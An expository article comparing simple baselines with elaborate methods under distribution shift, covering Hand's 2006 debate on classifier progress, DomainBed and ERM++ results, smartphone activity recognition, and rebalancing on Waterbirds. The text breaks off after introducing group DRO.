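# Simple baselines against sophisticated methods under hard distribution shift

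## What counts as a simple method, and what makes a shift hard?

Distribution shift occurs when the data on which a machine-learning model is tested or used follow a different probability distribution from its training data. For example, a hospital may buy a risk score developed on other hospitals' patients, or a bank may judge this year's applicants by a rule fitted to loans from three years ago. Accuracy often falls in such cases, and researchers have designed many methods to limit the fall. In several benchmarks, these methods did no better than ordinary training, rebalanced data, a linear model or a plain average. That finding is easy to overstate, because the meaning of "simple" varies between studies, and the shifts vary at least as much.

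### Risk, training data and test data

Let $P$ be the distribution behind the training examples, each of them a pair of an input $x$ and a label $y$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong a model $f$ is on one example (0 for the right class and 1 for a wrong one, say). The risk of the model on $P$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, since nobody has more than a finite sample of $n$ examples. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the technical name for ordinary training, looks instead for the model with the lowest average loss on the sample:

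$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Held-out examples from $P$ are in-distribution (ID) data. Examples from some other distribution $Q$ are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and $Q$ is not in the formula. Hyperparameters are choices that training leaves open, such as the size of a network or the number of passes over the data. Developers set them by training several candidates and keeping the one that does best on validation data, which are labelled examples not used for fitting. These examples usually come from $P$ as well.

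Two measures of a model under shift, its OOD performance and its drop (ID performance minus OOD performance), can rank models differently. *Epistemic Compression* (2026), a preprint that favours simpler models for high-stakes uses, compares logistic regression with a neural network on hospital records using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In its worst period the network scored 0.740 and logistic regression 0.716. The preprint still names logistic regression the winner, because its score hardly moved between the first environment and a later one, while the network's fell by 0.194. On these figures, a hospital choosing between the two would do better with the network.

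### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ factors as $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$. Much of the vocabulary of distribution shift describes which factor changed.

- Covariate shift, or X-shift: the inputs change and the relation of label to input stays. A survey team that works near a college campus will interview too many people under 25, though age bears on employment there as it does elsewhere.
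- Y|X-shift, or concept shift: the relation itself changes. An income that makes a household comfortable in a small town leaves it poor in an expensive city.
- Label shift: the classes change in frequency, while each class looks the same as before. During a flu epidemic more patients have flu, with the usual symptoms.
- Subpopulation shift: the same groups occur in different proportions. A photo collection contains few faces from one ethnic group, and the users of the finished product include many.

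The categories overlap. For example, label shift also changes $P(y\mid x)$, since a fever is stronger evidence of flu during an epidemic than at other times.

### What makes a shift hard

A shift is mild when the training data contain what the new task needs, but in the wrong proportions. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives an example on each side of this boundary, both using US census data to predict whether a person has a job. In the first, the training set had too many people aged 25 or under. A model trained on it reached 69% accuracy on the general population, and a new model trained on the same data, reweighted to resemble that population, reached 80%. In the second, the training set had nobody over 25. The model reached 66%, and reweighting could not help because there were no older people to weight. A new model trained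 with additional samples from all ages reached 73%.

A change in how labels depend on inputs, called a Y|X-shift, can hurt a model even on familiar inputs. Cai and colleagues trained an employment model in West Virginia that was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately caused the drop by withholding education from the model, because Marylanders tend to be more educated. With education added, a model trained only on West Virginia data reached 70% in Maryland. So whether a shift counts as a Y|X-shift depends partly on which variables someone chose to record.

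A shift lowers accuracy most when it reverses a cue the model has learned to rely on. In an example from *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), most of the ellipses in training are blue and most of the hearts are red, so a model can learn colour instead of shape. Suppose colour matches shape in 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The accuracy of a two-class model that relies on colour alone then falls from 90% to 10%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

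### Why the size of a fall does not reveal its cause

All of these failures look alike in a results table. To separate them, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the change in average loss as a sum of two parts. Let $Z_P(x)$ and $Z_Q(x)$ be the expected loss at input $x$ under each distribution. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[Z_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[Z_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_Q[Z_Q-Z_P]$$

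The bracketed part measures the effect of different inputs, and the last term measures the effect of a changed relation between inputs and labels. But $Z_P(x)$ is undefined for inputs that never occur under $P$. Cai and colleagues address this by using a shared distribution, concentrated on inputs common to training and test. They estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and giving more weight to inputs it cannot classify confidently. The fall in performance then splits into three parts: a larger share of hard but familiar cases, a changed relation between inputs and labels on shared inputs, and poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

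In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this split to income prediction from census records. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, and 89% of that fall came from a change in the relation between features and label (a Y|X-shift). Between mostly younger and mostly older Californians, accuracy fell by 11.2 points, none of it from a Y|X-shift. Liu and colleagues constructed the age shift because nearly all the natural shifts in their data were Y|X-shifts.

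The cause of a performance drop can differ even between two models on the same data. Cai and colleagues trained models on satellite images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. They compared ERM with DANN, which trains a network's internal features until a classifier can no longer distinguish training images from test images. DANN did no better than ERM on the later images. Most of ERM's drop came from a change in the distribution of its features. DANN reduced that change, as designed, but increased the change in what its features implied about the label, which caused most of its own drop.

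A small drop in overall accuracy can also be misleading. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts hospital readmission with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, but accuracy may drop enough within some group of patients to harm them.

### Senses of "simple"

The studies that favour simple methods set quite different pairs against each other.

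| What is simple | Simple side | Elaborate side |
|---|---|---|
| The model: fewer parameters | Logistic regression | A neural network |
| The training objective | ERM | An added penalty or a worst-case objective |
| The handling of data | Resampling so that rare groups count for more | A special training algorithm for the same groups |
| Behaviour after training | A fixed model | A model that adjusts itself to the new data |
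| The use of the input | Predicting the mean or the commonest class | Any model that uses the input |

A method can be simple in one respect and elaborate in another. ERM applied to an enormous network, for example, has a simple objective but a complex model. In particle physics, *The Pareto Frontier of Resilient Jet Tagging* (2025) reports a trade-off between a classifier's performance and its resilience, with model complexity as a primary driver. It also reports that more sophisticated training, such as knowledge distillation (teaching one model to imitate another), improved the weaker architectures, so its results support both simple models and elaborate training.

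### Hand's argument

Well before large neural networks became common, Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that the newer classifiers of the time, including neural networks and support vector machines, had much less of a practical advantage than published comparisons suggested. His simple method was linear discriminant analysis, which dates from the 1930s. It multiplies each input variable by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a threshold.

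He starts from diminishing returns. Fitting a model captures the largest regularities first, so later refinements have less left to explain. Hand works this out for $d$ predictors that each have correlation $\tau$ with the outcome and $\rho$ with one another. His formula for the share of the outcome's variance that remains unexplained simplifies to

$$V(d) = 1 - \frac{d\,\tau^2}{1+(d-1)\rho}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ and uncorrelated predictors, each predictor removes a quarter of the variance, so four remove all of it. With $\rho = 0.9$, the first still removes a quarter, but all the later ones together remove less than three more percentage points. The exact weights often matter little too. When the predictors correlate strongly with one another, an equal-weight sum correlates strongly with any other sum that has non-negative weights. Statisticians call this the flat maximum effect.

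Hand picked ten data sets at random and found the lowest error rate he could in the literature for each. He then calculated how much of the improvement over the majority-class rule, which assigns every case to the most common class, the linear method already achieved. The share ranged from 85% to 100% and exceeded 90% in seven of the ten. The table below shows five of the data sets, with the last column calculated from his figures.

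| Data set | Majority-class error | Linear error | Best error | Share of gain | Linear ÷ best error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 90.7% | 5.9 |
| Satimage | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 88.9% | 1.9 |
| Splice | 47.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 94.5% | 1.7 |
| Pima | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 84.8% | 1.1 |
| Heart Cleveland | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

Under drift, small gains are worth having only if the fine detail behind them lasts, and Hand expected coarse features of a population to outlast fine ones. He had records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a linear rule and a decision tree to every second customer among the first 5,000, then followed both rules up to the 60,000th. The tree began with the lower cost-weighted error, but its lead started to shrink at around the 40,000th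 customer. A lender must wait two years to learn how a two-year loan turned out, and Hand calculated that the bank would have been considering roughly its 40,000th customer by then, so the tree's advantage began to fade just as the bank could first have used it. This is one tree on one bank's data, and Hand reports a shrinking lead but no reversal.

Hand had other uncertainties in mind besides drift. A lender learns the outcome only for applicants it accepted, so its training data misrepresent the people who will apply. A bank may define default as three months of arrears and later change it to four. If some labels are wrong, the apparent odds between two classes shrink towards even, which distorts decisions whenever one kind of error is worse than the other. Hand also distrusted the published comparisons, because inventors know how to get the best out of their own methods and some methods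 will do well on a popular collection of data sets by chance. He argued that any of these problems could outweigh a gain of a point or two.

### The discussion of 2006

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, one of several replies the journal printed, accepted most of Hand's premises but rejected the conclusion. The linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method in more than half of the ten data sets, and nearly six times as many in one. He pointed out that if a zip-code reader makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail, so costs depend on the number of errors rather than the share of attainable gain.

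His other objection is more fundamental and concerns what "simple" means. Nearly all modern methods have a regularization parameter, which limits how closely the model may fit its training data. Someone who expects drift can increase the regularization, and should increase it further than validation on old data suggests. Older methods mostly fix it at an arbitrary level, which can be far too low. Where predictors greatly outnumber examples, as in much of bioinformatics, plain logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis fail completely. An old method therefore won't necessarily resist drift better than a new one.

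Lending practice fits Hand's account better. Gayler (2006), in a *Comment* on credit scoring, reported that the oldest data behind a scoring model are commonly three years old when a lender starts using it, and that the model may then run for three years or more. Lenders had strong financial reasons to adopt better methods, yet mostly kept to simple regressions. Gayler thought that a tree might eventually perform worse than the linear model, and proposed fitting the linear model first and then using a tree to model only what it leaves unexplained. Gayler was reporting a practitioner's experience and gave no measurements.

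Stine (2006), in *Comment*, sympathized with Hand but wanted real cases in which complex models had failed. To show how little Hand's idealized example proves, he built his own with four predictors equally correlated with the outcome. The first predictor explains 3% of the variance, the first two 11%, the first three 24% and all four 100%, so each adds more than the one before. He also described a hiring model of his that failed because of drift. It took two years to see which employees succeeded, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. He doubted that any model, simple or complex, would have worked.

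*Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006) gives more systematic evidence of diminishing returns. On 15 data sets, Holte compared the majority-class rule with decision trees of one level, which use a single variable, and of two levels. By the figures in his table, the first level added an average of 16.6 percentage points of accuracy and the second added 5.4. In four of the sets, however, the second level added more than the first. In one of these, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 66.1% with the first level and to 86.9% with the second. Holte advised starting with the simplest rule and moving on only if it proves inadequate. He also noted that cost curves can help manage some uncertainty. A cost curve plots a classifier's expected cost against a single quantity that combines the unknown class frequencies with the unknown costs of each error, so a user can see where one classifier starts to do better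 than another. This handles label shift, but Holte knew of no remedy for changes within a class.

In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) conceded some points about regularization but kept the rest of his argument. He thought he and Friedman were both right about the table, since zip codes hardly change and a ratio of errors suits them. In a fast-changing field, he would not put much trust even in a tenfold improvement if it took the error rate from 0.001 to 0.0001. Stine's request was hard to meet because, for any particular case of drift that Hand might present, someone could build a still more elaborate model that would handle it and perform better. He wrote that he was defending "simple is better" as a claim about people who do not know how their problem departs from the textbook.

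With that condition, the claim is about averages over many problems, so one success or failure cannot settle it. A fair test needs many shifts that nobody has specially prepared the methods for. The best-known modern attempt is DomainBed, a benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that compares ERM with methods designed for unseen domains. Its results cast doubt on those methods, but Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models and found progress over ERM, especially from pretraining and data augmentation.

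## Do training methods designed for unseen domains beat ordinary training?

Domain generalization means training on data from several sources, or domains, each with its own distribution, to predict well on a domain from which no data were available. A developer might have scans from three hospitals and need a model for a fourth. Ordinary training (ERM) pools the scans and ignores which hospital each came from. Methods designed for unseen domains use that information, but when researchers tuned both equally, these methods mostly did not beat ERM by more than about a point. Larger gains have come from better pretraining, data augmentation and weight averaging, all of which can also be used with ERM.

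### What the methods assume

Each method assumes that something stays the same across the training domains and will stay the same in the new one. We can describe what that is by splitting a network into a featurizer $\phi$, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a classifier $w$, which turns those numbers into a prediction. ERM minimizes only the sum of $R_d(w\circ\phi)$ over the training domains, where $R_d$ is the risk on domain $d$.

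CORAL assumes that good features have the same distribution in every domain. It adds a penalty for differences in their means $\mu_d$ and covariances $C_d$:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\;\sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{d<e}\Big(\lVert\mu_d-\mu_e\rVert^2+\lVert C_d-C_e\rVert_F^2\Big)$$

If the features of sketches differ on average from those of photographs, training pushes the two together, and $\lambda$ sets how hard.

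Domain-adversarial training (DANN) has the same aim but measures the difference with a second classifier $c$, which tries to guess the domain from the features. With $L_{\text{dom}}$ as the loss of that guess, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi,w}\;\max_{c}\;\sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{dom}}(c\circ\phi)$$

Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower its loss and the featurizer to raise that same loss. If one domain contains more dogs than another, forcing the overall feature distributions to match can make dogs harder to distinguish from other animals. A variant called C-DANN therefore matches the distributions separately for each label.

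Invariant risk minimization (IRM) allows the features to be distributed differently. It requires that one classifier be the best possible classifier on those features in every training domain:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\;\sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_d(w'\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } d$$

If colour matches shape in 90% of images in one domain and 80% in another, a classifier that sees only colour should be 90% confident in the first and 80% confident in the second. No single colour classifier is optimal in both, so requiring one classifier to be optimal in every domain rules out colour. Shape is allowed because it determines the label equally well everywhere. Enforcing this constraint directly means solving one optimization problem inside another, which takes a lot of compute. In practice, developers instead penalize the gradient of each domain's loss with respect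 to the classifier, because that gradient is zero at an optimum.

Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) connect IRM and CORAL in *Moment Alignment*. They treat IRM as matching the first derivatives of the domains' losses with respect to the classifier, and CORAL as matching the second derivatives. Their bound on the error in a new domain assumes that the new domain is a weighted mixture of the training domains. They consider this assumption mild, but a hospital with a new kind of scanner could violate it.

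### DomainBed

Until 2020, papers on domain generalization used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, so their results were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to run the methods under the same conditions. It contains seven image datasets. Two are synthetic variants of the MNIST handwritten digits, one rotated and one coloured. The other five are PACS (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), VLCS (photographs from four collections), Office-Home, Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras in different places) and DomainNet, the largest, with 345 classes.

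The nine algorithms were ERM, IRM, CORAL, DANN, C-DANN, MMD, Mixup, MLDG and group distributionally robust optimization (DRO). MMD matches feature distributions using another measure of distance, and Mixup trains on blends of examples from different domains. MLDG uses meta-learning to train a model to generalize from some domains to others, and group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors.

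Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn as the test domain and trained on the rest. For every algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so that their error bars would account for luck in the hyperparameter search. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, and accuracy on Colored MNIST alone, under three rules for choosing among the trained models.

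| Algorithm | Average: training-domain | Average: leave-one-out | Average: oracle | Colored MNIST: training-domain | Colored MNIST: leave-one-out | Colored MNIST: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 29.9 | 57.6 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 | 51.9 | 31.2 | 58.4 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 | 51.6 | 36.9 | 58.4 |
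| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 29.0 | 58.3 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 31.1 | 62.0 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 32.2 | 61.2 |

These figures come from the 2020 preprint. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2021, and later papers report slightly different scores for the same methods. No method beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the three rules.

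Results varied somewhat across datasets. With training-domain selection, Mixup beat ERM on Office-Home, 69.0 to 67.5, and DANN beat it on VLCS, 78.7 to 77.4, but both did worse than ERM on DomainNet. IRM's average was one point below ERM's, mostly because of DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7 and ERM 41.2.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared their ERM with the best previously published results. It scored higher on all four datasets they list, for example 85.7 to 84.5 on PACS and 67.5 to 65.5 on Office-Home. They suspected that the gains came from a larger network (ResNet-50, where most earlier work had used ResNet-18), strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, on the rotated digits, more training data. They warned that this doesn't refute the earlier papers, because some of the competing methods might outperform ERM with the same improvements. The eight competing methods in the table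 already had them, so the warning applies mainly to the thirty or so other algorithms whose published scores Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected without rerunning them.

### Choosing a model without the test domain

Training with twenty hyperparameter settings produces twenty models, from which researchers must choose one. The choice is easy in ordinary machine learning, where validation data come from the same distribution as the test data, but domain generalization has no such data. DomainBed compares three rules for choosing a model.

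- Training-domain validation: hold out a fifth of each training domain, pool these examples, and pick the model that is most accurate on them. This assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- Leave-one-domain-out: for each hyperparameter setting, train several models, each without one of the training domains, and test each on the domain it missed. Pick the setting with the best average and retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that the old and new domains are draws from one larger population of domains.
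- Oracle: pick the model that is most accurate on labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one look per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training, and did not regard the result as a valid benchmark score.

The choice of model-selection rule matters most on Colored MNIST, where colour helps to predict the label but how it relates to the label changes between domains. A model that relies on colour can do well on held-out data from the training domains and then fail on the test domain. ERM's accuracy on this dataset was 52.0%, 34.2% or 58.5%, depending on the rule. With training-domain validation, all nine algorithms scored within half a point of one another. With the oracle, IRM reached 70.2%, nearly 12 points above ERM. IRM's search therefore produced models that coped with the change between domains, but they could not be identified using the training domains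 alone.

Colored MNIST also accounts for IRM's higher average under oracle selection. Over the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7 and IRM about 69. MMD's lead under leave-one-domain-out selection also disappears without Colored MNIST.

A developer with labelled examples from the new domain could use them to choose hyperparameters, as in oracle selection, but could also simply train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete, and that its inventors should supply one. They also asked researchers to label oracle results clearly and never to compare them with baselines tuned without an oracle.

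### What counts as ordinary training

The disagreement that Wiles and colleagues reported between their more favourable results and DomainBed's is smaller than it sounds, because much of what they counted as progress over ERM was already part of ERM in DomainBed. Their baseline was a ResNet with no pretraining or augmentation, though they did oversample rare combinations of attributes. DomainBed's ERM started from a pretrained network and used augmentation on every dataset except the digits.

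They tested 19 methods on six image datasets under three kinds of shift. The methods included different architectures, augmentation, pretraining, methods that reweight examples or adapt to new data, and five domain generalization methods, among them IRM, CORAL and DANN. When the training data contained a misleading cue, the best method was CycleGAN, a network that learns to repaint an image with a different value of the misleading attribute, such as another colour, and so supplies combinations missing from the training data. When some attribute values were rare in training, pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did best. When values were absent from training, pretraining and standard augmentation were the most consistent. The domain generalization methods sometimes helped, DANN most of all, but were rarely much better than standard augmentation.

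No method performed best in every case, and the results could depend on which attribute the methods had to predict. Wiles and colleagues tested methods on a dataset of simple coloured shapes. At least some made errors when predicting the shape of objects in unseen colours, but all of them generalized perfectly when predicting the colour of unseen shapes.

Two of the datasets Wiles and colleagues used come from WILDS, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues built from shifts that occur in real applications. Camelyon17 involves detecting cancer in tissue images from different hospitals, and iWildCam involves identifying animals in pictures from cameras in different places. Pretraining was very useful on the synthetic datasets, but it was not among the best methods on either of these two when the test attribute was new. The best methods on Camelyon17 were augmentation and DANN, which was designed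 for unseen domains. On iWildCam, a change of architecture worked best. Augmentation has to suit the data. Randomly altering colours hurt performance on the tissue images but was essential on two of the synthetic datasets. Wiles and colleagues note that the largest improvements on WILDS as a whole had come from bigger models and better augmentation.

For these two datasets, Wiles and colleagues chose models using validation data from a domain used for neither training nor testing. WILDS supplies such a set. This approach is a practical compromise between DomainBed's model-selection rules, provided someone can get labels from an extra hospital or camera.

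### A stronger version of ERM

If ERM benefits from better engineering, DomainBed's version may have been too weak a baseline. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) keeps ERM's objective and improves nearly all the rest of the training procedure. It uses validation data to choose how long to train, then retrains on all the data, including the validation data. It starts from better pretrained weights and trains only the new final layer for the first few hundred steps, so that large early updates don't damage the pretrained features. It also averages the network's weights during training.

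The table shows average accuracy with ResNet-50 on the five DomainBed datasets that aren't built from digits. MIRO keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network, SWAD averages weights during training, and DIWA averages the weights of many separately trained models.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 64.5 |
| MIRO | 65.9 |
| SWAD | 66.9 |
| ERM++ with the usual starting weights | 67.6 |
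| DIWA | 68.0 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 68.1 |
| ERM++ | 68.9 |
| MIRO added to ERM++ | 69.4 |

Better starting weights raise ERM++'s score by 1.3 points, which is more than its lead over the best earlier method. With the usual weights, ERM++ scores half a point below MIRO with SWAD but still far above CORAL. DIWA needs about 15 times the computation of a short ERM++ run that reaches 68.4.

Weight averaging contributes most to ERM++, whose score drops to 65.9 without it. But SWAD, which is also a form of weight averaging, was first introduced as a domain generalization method, so a technique can be the sophisticated method in one comparison and part of the baseline in a later one. ERM++ is simple in its objective, which has no extra terms and uses domain labels only to draw equal numbers of examples from each domain, but the rest of its training recipe is fairly long.

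The starting weights matter even more for vision transformers, a newer kind of network. Teterwak and colleagues ran the same method from four sets of pretrained weights, and the averages ranged from 65.3 with weights trained on ImageNet to 78.6 with weights from DINOv2. The methods in DomainBed differed by less than two points under training-domain selection, compared with 13 points here. Some of the benefit may come from pretraining data that resemble the test domains. But DINOv2 weights also helped on two WILDS datasets that look less like typical web images. Accuracy rose from 48.1% with ResNet-50 to 54.8% with DINOv2 on satellite images, and from 89.4% to 95.9% on tissue images.

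The claim that ERM++ improves on ERM by more than 15 points with vision transformers needs more caution. Teterwak and colleagues list ERM at 61.1. A later paper, *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), lists it at 72.2 with a transformer of the same size, starting from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images. Both papers list the same average for MIRO, 73.7, so its advantage over ERM is 12.6 points using the first ERM figure and 1.5 using the second.

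### Activity recognition from smartphones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classification. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) makes a similar comparison on motion data. The models had to recognize activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs from three seconds of accelerometer and gyroscope readings. The new domain was a different dataset, with different people and phones, in one set of tests, and a different position on the body, such as the shin instead of the waist, in the other.

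They crossed four networks with thirteen training objectives, five ways of initializing the network and four versions of its architecture, in more than 410,000 runs. They chose hyperparameters and checkpoints using only data from the training domains. With these settings, none of the twelve alternative objectives significantly beat plain ERM on new datasets, and several were significantly worse. On new body positions, no difference was significant. ERM++ came closest to beating ERM, with a gain of 0.8 points on new datasets.

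Napoli and Borin also counted how often each method beat plain ERM across the whole hyperparameter search. The table shows a selection. Fish aligns the gradients of different domains, SDMix trains on blended examples, and VREx penalizes differences between the domains' risks. DDG keeps the ERM objective but changes the architecture so that the network can adjust its convolution filters to each input.

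| Change to plain ERM | Wins on new datasets | Wins on new positions | Wins overall | Mean change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDG | 56.9% | 58.3% | 57.5% | +1.2 |
| ERM++ | 47.9% | 60.4% | 52.9% | 0.0 |
| SDMix | 42.2% | 54.0% | 46.9% | −0.8 |
| Fish | 35.1% | 62.2% | 45.9% | −0.5 |
| CORAL | 32.9% | 52.1% | 40.6% | −1.2 |
| Group DRO | 31.4% | 52.7% | 39.9% | −0.8 |
| VREx | 21.2% | 52.1% | 33.6% | −4.6 |

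The overall figures combine different results for new datasets and new positions. On new datasets, every alternative objective lost to ERM more often than it won. On new positions, ten of the twelve won more often than they lost, though no average gain exceeded 1.4 points. These counts include results from badly chosen hyperparameters, so they favour methods that work without careful tuning. The results at the selected settings are more relevant to a developer who tunes carefully. The alternatives do less badly at those settings, but there is still no clear winner.

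Combinations did better. ERM++ with DDG gained 2.9 points over plain ERM on new datasets, and adding a form of self-supervised pretraining to the pair gained 4.9 points on new positions. Napoli and Borin ranked the 260 combinations by accuracy on the test domains, so the gains of the best ones are probably partly luck.

Luck is unlikely to explain all of the gain. DDG appears in all ten of the best combinations on new datasets and nine of the ten best on new positions, and by itself it gave a significant gain of 1.4 points on new datasets. This is a success for a more complex model, though the training objective used with it was often still a version of ERM.

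Model selection remained a problem, as in DomainBed. The best pipelines that changed objective, initialization and architecture together beat ERM on new positions by an average of 2.0 points when checkpoints were chosen using training-domain data, and by 7.6 points when they were chosen using test-domain labels. Some of the larger gain is due to chance, because it comes from picking the best of about 100 checkpoints per run on the test labels. A selection rule that doesn't use those labels therefore couldn't recover the whole difference.

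### Recent methods that claim to win

With a large pretrained model, a simple method can mean freezing the whole network and training only a linear classifier on its features. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method, applied to CLIP, averages 75.7 on the five datasets. That is higher than the 72.2 that Pan and colleagues list for ERM, which updates every weight, and higher than MIRO's 73.7. The figures come from different papers, but they fit the common worry that fine-tuning on a few domains destroys some of what the network learned in pretraining.

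Pan and colleagues address this worry by keeping the ERM loss but updating very few weights. They train only the weights whose gradients are large in every training domain and similar across domains, and freeze the rest. On Office-Home, this changes about 500 of the network's 86 million weights and raises average accuracy from 72.2% to 76.4%.

For each dataset, Pan and colleagues searched over 240 possible settings, combining eight levels of sparsity, two learning rates, five dropout rates and three sizes of validation set. The comparison is fair only if ERM had a similar search. They also tried the method on four numbers of layers. The 76.4 figure is the best of the four test averages, but even the worst, 75.1, is well above ERM. Their table leaves out ERM++, which reached 76.9 from CLIP weights in tests by Teterwak and colleagues. The new method therefore beats plain ERM but has not been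 shown to beat a well-engineered version of it. Chen and colleagues claim only that their own method, which matches first and second derivatives across domains, equals the best existing methods on selected DomainBed datasets.

Lyou and colleagues claim much more. They fix one target vector for each class, namely the vector that CLIP's text encoder produces for "a photo of a [class]", and train the image network to send every picture of that class towards it. The loss has three parts:

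$$L = L_{\text{sem}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{align}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{comp}}$$

The first part classifies each image by its nearest target. The second pulls the average of each class towards its target, and the third packs images of the same class tightly together, regardless of domain. The method averages 75.4 with ResNet-50 and 86.3 with CLIP, compared with 68.3 and 79.2 for the best competing results in the paper's table.

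They set $\beta_1=0.1$ and $\beta_2=1$ using ResNet-50 on PACS and kept these values for all other datasets and networks. This limits tuning to the other datasets, although PACS itself counts toward the average. The main table doesn't include ERM or ERM++. Compared with the 68.9 that Teterwak and colleagues report for ERM++ with ResNet-50, the lead would be 6.5 points. That is several times larger than any advantage in DomainBed, so it deserves an independent test of both methods under the same conditions.

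The ablations suggest that the meaning of the text only partly explains the results. On Office-Home, random vectors in place of the text vectors still gave 76.6%, against 79.0% for the full method. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, random vectors gave only 36.4%, against 58.3% for the full method. But text vectors without the second and third parts of the loss did no better there, at 35.5%, and adding the packing term alone raised accuracy to 57.6%.

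## Do robust training methods beat rebalancing the data when a misleading cue fails?

Domain generalization deals with sources absent from the training data, but a model can also fail on a group that is present but rare, especially when a cue that works for most examples is wrong for that group. Some training algorithms are designed to concentrate on such groups. A simpler alternative is to rebalance the data so that rare groups count as much as common ones, then train as usual. On most of the standard tests, rebalancing by group does about as well as these algorithms. The clearest exception is a text dataset where the misleading cue is uncommon. Rebalancing by class alone is riskier and can hurt performance on the group where the model does worst.

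### Waterbirds

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. A model has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the number of training images in each group, but appears to swap the landbird and waterbird counts. The table below swaps them back, because *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes landbirds as the larger class.

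| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95.0%, but gets every bird in the two small groups wrong. A model that misclassified only the 56 waterbirds on land would be 98.8% accurate on average and 0% accurate on that group. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy on any group. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% for ERM on Waterbirds.

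The counts also show what rebalancing can and can't do. Among training images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1, and this ratio has two sources:

$$\frac{3498}{56}=\frac{3498/3682}{56/1113}\times\frac{3682}{1113}\approx 18.9\times 3.3$$

The 18.9 is there because landbirds appear on land much more often than waterbirds do, and the 3.3 because the dataset has more landbirds overall. Balancing the two classes removes only the 3.3, while balancing all four groups removes both, so the background no longer helps predict the type of bird.

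### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which did slightly worse than ERM in DomainBed, is the best-known special algorithm for this problem. Here a group is a combination of a class and an attribute, such as waterbirds on land. If $R_g(f)$ is the risk of model $f$ on group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_f\,\max_g\,R_g(f)\;=\;\min_f\,\max_q\,\sum_g q_g R_g(f)$$

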